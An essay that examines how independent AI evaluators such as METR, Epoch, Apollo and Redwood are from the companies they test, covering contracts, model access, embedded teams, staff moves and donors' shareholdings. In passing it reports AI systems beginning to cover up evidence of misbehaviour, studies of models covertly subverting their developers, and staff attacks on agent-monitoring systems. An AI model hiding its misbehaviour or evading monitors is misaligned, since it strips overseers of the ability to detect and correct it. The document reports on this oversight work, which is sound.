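Epoch's work for OpenAI led to the best-known dispute over a developer paying for an independent test. In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of several hundred original mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them, and a single problem could take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems secret, because a model trained on a problem may simply reproduce the answer. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

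On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark around then, in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025 someone pointed this out on the forum LessWrong and complained that many people who had worked on the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally. Epoch was holding back a further set to check results independently.

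Critics complained that some of the mathematicians might have declined to write problems for OpenAI if they had known of its involvement, and that Epoch had taken that choice away from them. They also said readers had less reason to believe o3's record score, because the public had understood FrontierMath to be a secret test, but OpenAI had seen many of the questions and answers beforehand.

Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, or that Epoch had adjusted anything in its client's favour. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Publishing an unwelcome score for a client's model is fairly good evidence that Epoch was independent, but it already looked less independent because readers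 had learned about the money late and from a footnote.

Epoch's contract gave OpenAI control over when Epoch could disclose the relationship and a copy of the test, neither of which a donor would be likely to ask for. Both resulted from the contract's terms rather than the payment itself, since Epoch could have taken the same money under a contract that required disclosure from the first day and withheld the solutions from OpenAI. Refusing money doesn't prevent secrecy either. METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with developers, even though no developer pays it.

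Epoch has since committed itself to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry", both of which it disclosed late for FrontierMath. It now lists its engagements with developers by company, year and project. It has continued to work for OpenAI, and its entries for 2026 include an audit of FrontierMath's data and a system for checking answers to a new set of open problems. Donors have paid for parts of the same programme. Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 in March 2025, two months after the dispute, to improve the benchmark, and Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of the open problems.

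Epoch's disclosure gives the amounts of nearly all its large donations, many to the dollar, but not what each company paid. Epoch also says that it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI is a client but can't work out what share of Epoch's income it provides, and that share largely determines how much Epoch has to fear from losing OpenAI.

### What refusal costs METR

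METR's refusal to take money from AI companies mainly hurts its hiring. Barnes explained in her fundraising post that developers' safety arguments for their models were becoming more complex and more dependent on the details of training. To judge such arguments, METR needs staff who know the latest research, and those people could work for the developers instead.

METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page. AI developers can also give their staff shares that may become very valuable, which METR cannot do because it is a charity. METR relies on donations to compete for staff with companies that have investors' money and product revenue, so every rise in pay at those companies makes it more expensive for METR to stay independent.

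By 2026, however, Barnes was saying that METR was short of talent rather than money. METR had about 35 employees then, according to Business Standard. Paying all of them its top advertised salary of $503,000 would cost about $17.6 million a year, and the $71 million in commitments it later received would cover four years of that. Fees from developers would do little to increase the number of qualified people, so refusing them hinders METR much less now than it did when Barnes wrote her fundraising post.

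METR's policy may also put other evaluators at a disadvantage, because a developer that can get METR's assessment for free has less reason to pay a newcomer. Barnes has written that METR doesn't want to discourage people from starting competing organisations, or to "camp the space". In the same comment she said that METR could not promise to evaluate every leading developer's models at short notice. This limited capacity probably protects METR's paid competitors more than its intentions do.

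The rule also depends on donors continuing to give. METR was able to ban gifts from AI companies' employees when it had plenty of other money, and its statement that it "has not accepted" company funding leaves it free to reconsider. If large donors do not renew their commitments, METR will have to choose between laying off staff and relaxing the rule.

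## How evaluators depend on AI companies without being paid

Even an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies needs their models and internal data, and often their permission to publish what it learns. It also recruits from the same small pool of researchers as the companies do. METR is the best example of how much influence companies still have over such an evaluator, because it works closely with several of them and charges them nothing.

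### Free tokens

METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, "which we use for evaluations, research, and engineering". Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

The free tokens METR uses to test a company's own model are hardly a gift, just as a carmaker isn't paying a magazine when it lends it a car to review. But the free tokens METR uses for research and engineering are in-kind support, meaning help given as goods or services. METR would otherwise have to buy them, so they lower its running costs as a donation would. METR's statement that it has not accepted funding from AI companies is therefore accurate only if "funding" means money.

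METR's description gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the free tokens are worth thousands or millions of dollars a year. To estimate their value fairly, they would need to know how many tokens METR uses on each model and multiply that by the model's public price, which METR would pay if the free supply stopped.

A company that threatened to stop supplying tokens would put the same kind of pressure on an evaluator as a donor who hints at not renewing a grant. The threat would probably have little effect on METR, which has about $71 million in commitments from donors and gets tokens from five companies, so it could buy what one of them withheld. An evaluator that depends on a single grant of half a million dollars would be more vulnerable.

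Evaluators now use AI agents to do some of their work, and the most capable agents come from the companies they investigate. Money doesn't solve this problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had so much material when they investigated the Hugging Face attack that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which is a reason to be careful about using one model to investigate another.

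### Access to unreleased models

An evaluator can buy tokens for a released model but depends on the developer for access to an unreleased one. The developer also decides how much time the evaluator gets and what else it can see. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave the researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access and information that were mostly unavailable to the public. METR received the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and OpenAI updated its answers to METR's questions about risk. In return, METR (2026) accepted a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post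 before publication.

METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes or whether METR had softened a sentence in advance to avoid an argument. OpenAI paid no fee, yet it had more control over the text than many paying clients would have under a contract that guaranteed editorial independence.

METR also tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may say that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should avoid broad claims about what no company can yet do, except in official communication. Developers would share less without such rules. But the rules stop some of the best-informed outsiders from speaking freely, so the public depends on METR's official documents, some of which developers can edit.

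Dependence on access has not stopped METR from criticising a developer. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI doing AI research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its question framing and the weight Anthropic put on the answers, since earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys.

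Three months later METR staff were inside Anthropic studying the same subject in much greater depth, so METR evidently didn't lose its access over the criticism. This is good evidence of how Anthropic responded to criticism in 2026, when it was publicly asking for more outside scrutiny, but weaker evidence of how other developers would respond, or how Anthropic would at a time when it found scrutiny less useful.

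METR's access is also uneven across companies. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR listed seven tests or reviews of Anthropic's models, monitoring systems or risk reports, and three of OpenAI's. The list omits some work, including the Hugging Face investigation, but if Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would lose the subject of much of its recent work, and donors could not make up for that loss.

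Developers also have something to lose if they cut off an evaluator. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it hoped inviting outside experts would "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. A company that dropped METR after a harsh report would lose some of that trust, because journalists and rival companies would notice. METR's reputation gives it protection that newer evaluators can't count on, because a company could stop inviting a little-known evaluator without anyone outside hearing about it.

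### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he too supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

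The proposal addresses a weakness in testing before release. An evaluator that gets a finished model for a few days learns little about how the company trained it, what its staff have already noticed, or how they use more capable unreleased models. Someone working inside the company can ask the staff about these things.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The company gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, as CNA reported. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

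UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR may explain publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can still publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

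These terms take away most of Anthropic's control over what METR publishes, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval for the whole post on its June evaluation. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. It put METR in the top tier and SecureBio in the bottom one, and an evaluator in a lower tier that hopes to move up has a reason to please the company.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The two are more alike in daily work than in legal position. A bank examiner works for the state, and the bank can't remove them. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation, and no law requires Anthropic to let them stay.

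### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord signed in September. The table lists these agreements beside Anthropic's.

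| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | A limit set by the company |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact a few kinds of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow questions | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The work stays within that run and the agreed access |
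| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer's intentions | OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo can speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

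Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but it can also reward behaviour that nobody wanted. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run, but it had asked for more. In October it proposed a broad study of the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's agents, and said that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR also agreed in principle on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but had not yet settled its scope.

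The critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Interviews matter, she said, because employees "help you find your blind spots". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried her comments, also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

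That condition gives OpenAI considerable control over what Apollo can learn, because employees cannot report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI knowing who they are. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thinks they could discourage others from being open with assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already made a public commitment.

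According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team in many cases. This gives the company more influence than choosing the evaluator alone would. OpenAI may have legitimate security reasons for vetting people who will see unreleased models. But unless the evaluator is free to report a refusal, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI rejected someone for security reasons or for asking awkward questions.

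OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurances for frontier models, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

OpenAI's assessors will see material that outsiders have rarely seen, including training records and monitoring data, so the programme improves on testing a finished model through an API. But it falls well short of what Altman promised and is narrower than what Anthropic granted METR a month earlier. METR works at both companies and charges neither, so payment can't explain why the two developers chose different terms.

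Of the four, Goodfire is the hardest to defend as an independent assessor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor, although it will also publish some findings. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor with a small stake may have no say in a particular report, but readers of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know if OpenAI's closest competitor still owns part of Goodfire.

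### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

Most people who understand how frontier developers train their models learned it by working for one. Evaluators therefore hire former employees of the companies they test, and those companies hire evaluators' staff.

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR. He is among those credited for evaluations and infrastructure in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI and three other developers. Bak-Coleman points out that METR did not mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI in the report's independence checklist. Bak-Coleman also cites Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions and contributed to the GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model's behaviour around mental health.

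Neither man hid the connection, but readers of the Transluce report would have had to look for it. Hewitt lists the consulting work on his website, and OpenAI named him in the system card.

It isn't clear which way having worked at an AI company biases an evaluator. Someone who has just left may want to protect former colleagues or may have left in frustration, but either way knows better than most people where to look for problems. Money is a stronger concern, because many people who leave AI companies keep shares in them. Barnes had this conflict of interest before she sold her OpenAI shares.

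Critics worry more about an evaluator's possible future job at an AI company than about a past one, because the company can still decide whether to offer the future job. The company can offer shares, so an individual evaluator may stand to gain from it even though their organisation has refused its money. METR's ban on fees doesn't address this, and its high salaries only partly help.

Friendships and family ties are harder to judge. Bak-Coleman complains that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard is lenient about family, friends and colleagues. An evaluator married to an employee of the company under evaluation can have a financial interest through the spouse's salary and shares, which is easy to disclose. Friendships involve no payment to disclose, and the field is so small that a rule against them would disqualify nearly everyone with the right knowledge.

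Embedding evaluators in AI companies will probably create more of these ties. Six METR employees now have space in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic's staff have instructions to treat them much like colleagues. This will let METR learn things that no document contains, but it also makes unfavourable reports more awkward to write, because the evaluators will know the people they criticise. Banking regulators have the same problem and commonly move their resident examiners between banks to limit it. METR is too small to move its staff around easily, and every developer it works with would have to agree.

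### The assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, combined most of these ties in a single piece of work. Anthropic has set itself a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By the time it gets there, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. In its August risk report it said it did not believe it had reached that point, and it invited METR to check, as described by Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

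METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and the company's own analyses, and it interviewed staff. This work was separate from the embedding arrangement, which began later. Rodriguez notes that METR's access was restricted but much greater than it expected.

The central measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. They improved 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is about two years of progress in one, the threshold that Anthropic said in its August report it had not reached.

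Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because its inside access let it include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Overall, METR estimated that the pace doubled on tasks with clear success criteria, though it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

METR found the speed-up harder to explain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though it stressed how uncertain that number was. Employees had estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people had answered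 with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

METR also gave reasons it might be wrong. The index consists of tasks that a program or a model can grade, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more dramatic. NDTV reported some disagreement within METR's team.

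Most readers could not judge these points for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has under the October embedding terms.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious if METR is right about the danger, because publishing how to accelerate AI research would spread the problem. But it also fits Anthropic's commercial interest, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month.

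During the assessment, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this in its report, but answered "No" on its independence checklist when asked whether anyone was working for the company at the same time, which was accurate because the question did not cover job talks.

The job talks matter more because the evidence is redacted, so readers have to trust the judgement of the people who saw it. If METR had been able to publish that evidence, readers could have checked the reasoning and mostly ignored one team member's job talks. METR disclosed the conflict, but readers can't correct for it without knowing how much that person contributed to the conclusions.

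The finding is weak evidence either way on whether METR was biased, because it was both good and bad for Anthropic. Investors about to buy shares would like to hear that the company is improving its models twice as fast as before, and that METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in the next 12 months. But the finding was also embarrassing, because Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slowdown. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

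Other details are better evidence of independence. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report at the same time and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An evaluator trying to please a future employer would have been tempted to leave that out. Mowshowitz reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the project as her colleagues' work, wrote publicly that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold. He was also surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If they had not expected one, the data led them to change their minds, which makes it less likely that they found only what they or their donors were looking for.

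### Whether METR is a check on Anthropic

In September 2026, before the embedding agreement and the November report, the writer SE Gyges published an essay called "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" Gyges argued that METR was not, because it was not independent, had too few staff and had no authority over the company.

The charge about independence is partly right. Anthropic chooses METR, supplies it with tokens and decides how much it can see. Since Gyges wrote, Anthropic has reduced its control over publication, but only for the embedded work, and it can still end the arrangement. But METR published two reviews in 2026, in May and November, that found fault with Anthropic's account of its own research, which suggests that its dependence has not made it useless as a critic. METR may still have decided not to make other criticisms, and outsiders can't know how many.

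Gyges's point about staff is easier to check. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and the six at Anthropic are more than a tenth of them. A team that size can't watch a whole company continuously, and METR also has work at OpenAI and elsewhere. Still, small teams have found real problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same to OpenAI's system and also found several. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI limited the time on site to six days, and a larger METR could not have extended it.

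More staff would help most with checking. Three investigators who have to leave their reading to unreliable AI agents will miss things that thirty might catch. A second team could also repeat the analysis that Anthropic redacted, under the same confidentiality terms. METR's new funding could pay for some of this if METR can find qualified people.

The strongest argument is that evaluators lack authority, and METR conceded much of it years ago. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight, and that outsiders should not regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR's role has grown since then, but it still can't demand a document or delay a release. A government regulator could do both, and could punish a company that refused.

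METR can embarrass a company, but this works only if the company cares about its reputation and the public can see enough to judge. After the November report, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, along with new steps on safety and security, none of which METR could have required.

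## How evaluators' donors are tied to AI companies

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but some of the people who fund AI safety work own part of the company. Critics argue that METR's refusal therefore achieves little, because a foundation that holds Anthropic shares can pass on gains from the company's success to an evaluator.

### Kevin Bass's claim

The best-known version of this charge came from the Substack writer Kevin Bass on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei proposed METR as an embedded evaluator. Bass published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances in a post on X that had nearly five million views when Protos covered it. Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on the growth of more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock that Dustin Moskovitz had put into Good Ventures. He wrote that this stock made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and that Good Ventures was the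 "overwhelming funder" of a network of safety groups. He concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll".

Bass also described a feedback loop in which a rising stock price lets the foundation pay for more warnings about AI. His example was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI. In his account, the warnings make Anthropic's models seem more powerful and build support for regulation that METR would help carry out, so everyone in the network has a strong incentive to continue. He called for a congressional investigation, and politicians soon made the same accusation.

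Bak-Coleman makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on one donor's fortune. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help start evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving". Few people would think that routing the money through a charity removed the influence. The comparison is a little unfair, since the donors are minority shareholders and not the companies themselves, but a foundation with a large holding in BP would still be an awkward sponsor for BP's safety inspector.

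Bass's charge holds for an evaluator only if the donor's money reaches the evaluator, the donor's wealth depends on the company, the donor can pressure the evaluator, and the evaluator's findings can affect the donor's wealth. A different charge, that evaluators and donors think alike, could be true without any of these conditions.

### The donors' Anthropic shares

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes, as summarised by Protos. Forbes didn't name the vehicle. It valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later said the stake was at most 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and 0.8% of that is about $7.7 billion, the figure Bass gives.

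That figure is an upper limit, and the true one may be much lower. Singh, in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, reports that funding rounds valued the company at just over $60 billion in early 2025 and $183 billion later that year. A $500 million stake would be about 0.8% of the company at the first value but less than 0.3% at the second, so the percentage depends heavily on which date the estimate describes. Each new round also creates shares, which reduces the percentage that earlier investors own.

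Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives two values for the company at the first day's close. One counts only existing shares, and the other, the fully diluted value, also counts shares the company is due to issue, for example to employees. The table applies both percentages and ignores the dilution from new shares.

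| Valuation of Anthropic | Stake of 0.27% | Stake of 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May 2026 funding round) | $2.6 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1.27 trillion (first day's close, existing shares) | $3.5 billion | $10.2 billion |
| $1.75 trillion (first day's close, fully diluted) | $4.8 billion | $14.0 billion |

Bass's claim that the stock makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio is harder to check. The foundation's latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private holdings into general categories and does not name Anthropic. If the shares come on top of the $10.1 billion, a stake of $7.7 billion would be 43% of the total. A 0.8% stake at the higher listing value would be more than half. Bass had not shown that the claim was true in September, though it may have become true since.

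Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." This addresses the concern that he wants to get richer, but Bass's argument is about the foundation's budget, and the foundation can give more when the shares rise. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. His answer is also narrow, because the couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

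Jaan Tallinn, who supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, may depend on Anthropic even more. He led its first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million at a valuation of $461 million. Singh does not say how much of this was Tallinn's own money. Each $1 million invested at that valuation bought about 0.2% of the company, a stake that would be worth nearly $1 billion today even if later rounds had diluted it by three quarters. If Tallinn has kept his shares, they are probably worth billions.

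Neither man can direct Anthropic. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. Amazon and Google each own more than 5% of Anthropic, much more than any charitable donor.

METR has a donor tied to Google, which Bass's post doesn't mention. Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's listed supporters, is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy. METR has assessed Google's internal models, and Google owns part of Anthropic. METR's list doesn't show how much of the Schmidts' money is still in Google's parent company, but a critic who counts only donors close to effective altruism will miss this kind of tie.

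### Whether the money reached METR

The charge that METR's donors tie it to AI companies is weakest at its first step, because no one has produced a record of a grant from Good Ventures to METR. The closest known funding is the roughly $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when the center housed METR's team.

METR received only a small amount of Tallinn's money. The $548,000 recorded for METR in SFF's 2025 round is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026 and about 4% of its 2024 revenue, so METR could lose it without laying anyone off.

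METR doesn't say which of its listed supporters contributed to the $71 million, so the sources of that money are mostly unknown. Besides the foundations, it thanks people such as David Farhi, Geoff Ralston and Steve Newman. A large Anthropic shareholder could also have given through a pooled fund or the Audacious Project without being named.

Good Ventures is unlikely to have made a large undisclosed grant to METR. Both Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving publish grant records, and both sets include grants to Apollo. A direct grant of many millions to METR would probably have appeared there too, and critics have had good reason to look for one. A small contribution through a pooled fund is quite possible, but it would give Moskovitz no say over METR.

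METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Its list of funders is consistent with this, but without the amounts it is unclear whether the support is broad or comes mostly from two or three donors.

Some accounts also make METR's income look much larger than it is. METR raised the $71 million in six months, so Protos doubled it to get annualised commitments of $142 million. This assumes that METR will keep raising the same sum every six months, but fundraising campaigns don't bring in regular income. Donors may also pay a commitment over several years, so even the first $71 million may not be one year's income.

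A $142 million income would be about 17 times what METR spent in 2024, and more than $2.8 million for each of its full-time staff. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) gives a more realistic scale, with a request for about $5 million in 2026 for each of METR's main lines of work. Running four of them would cost $20 million a year, so the $71 million would last about three and a half years.

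### Apollo, Redwood and Epoch

The first two links are much stronger for other organisations, as the table shows.

| Recipient | Documented money | Donor's tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 through SFF in 2025 | Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic |
| METR | About $17 million through the Audacious Project | The donors to this award are not public |
| Apollo Research | $3.7 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 | Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation holds Anthropic shares |
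| Redwood Research | $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 | Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money |
| Epoch AI | About $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022 | Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money |

Apollo's $3.7 million is hard to set against a budget, because its income and spending went through its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities. A rough comparison is still possible. The second grant came eleven months after the first, and if Apollo had used up the first by then, it was spending about $1.7 million of Open Philanthropy's money a year. At METR's 2024 rate of spending, both grants together would have lasted less than six months. But Apollo was a new organisation, and for such a young evaluator this was probably a large part of its income. That share has presumably fallen since Apollo became a company and raised money from investors.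 (Tarbell's two awards from Coefficient also total $3.7 million, which is a coincidence.)

Redwood's dependence on Coefficient is easier to see, because Coefficient helped start it and still funds it. When Smith asked whether safety organisations such as Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger answered that they "clearly would not". Redwood also worked with METR on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so money from a fortune that includes Anthropic shares helped pay for a report critical of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor.

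Bass focuses on the risk that evaluators will be lenient toward Anthropic, but a donor with Anthropic shares could also benefit if evaluators treated Anthropic's rivals harshly. There is no sign that this happened here. OpenAI invited the investigators, and the attack was already public. Still, applying Bass's test consistently means asking about findings on every developer.

Epoch AI is the clearest case. It lists three grants from Coefficient in 2026, worth about $26 million together, one of which pays for its computing. It also publishes scores for Anthropic's models. If donors' shareholdings distorted evaluators' measurements, Epoch would be a more sensible place to look than METR. Its published scores are also easier for outsiders to check than a confidential risk assessment.

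### What a donor could do, and what a finding is worth

Coefficient puts pressure on these groups mainly by deciding whether to renew their grants. Its staff recommend whether to renew, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires them to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could affect their judgement, and to update the list at least once a year. Depending on the conflict, the legal team may ask for an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff are also not allowed to trade in companies on a restricted list.

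These rules cover the private interests of staff, but Moskovitz's foundation holds the Anthropic shares. A grant officer with no investments and no friends at Anthropic could therefore pass every check while recommending money that comes partly from the company's growth. The shareholding would affect a grant only if Moskovitz and Tuna pressed the staff, or if the staff protected the foundation's assets without being asked. Bass gives no example of either.

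The gain from doing so would also be very small, and the evaluator would be risking its reputation for it. Suppose an evaluator's report raised Anthropic's share price by 1%. If the foundation held the maximum 0.8% of the company, its stake would gain $140 million at the fully diluted value. If it gave away a tenth of its assets each year, it could give an extra $14 million a year, spread over global health, farm animals and all its other causes. If an eighth of that went to AI safety, the whole field would receive about $1.75 million more a year, and any one evaluator would get only a fraction of it.

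Market swings also seem to change the value of these holdings far more than evaluators' reports do. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, a drop METR had no part in, and a holder of 0.8% lost about $2 billion on paper in a few hours. Two weeks earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. The shares still sold at $83 each, above the data firm PitchBook's estimate of $79. One listing doesn't show how investors would respond to a worse report.

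If an evaluator concluded that Anthropic's best model was too dangerous to use, a large shareholder could lose billions, and the foundation might well have less to give. The small-gain argument doesn't apply in this rare case, which is when an evaluator's honesty matters most. However, Bass goes too far when he writes that many of METR's funders would "go under" with Anthropic. Good Ventures, for example, also owns shares in hundreds of listed companies.

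A deeper problem with the feedback loop theory is that no finding METR could publish would count against it. Bass argues that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic, but also that frightening messages about AI help Anthropic by making its products seem powerful. By this reasoning, both reassuring and alarming reports raise the share price. A more careful version would predict a particular kind of result, for example that Anthropic's models are very capable but that the company has them under control. METR's 2026 reports only partly fit this prediction, because they found rapid progress but also criticized Anthropic's own account of its risks.

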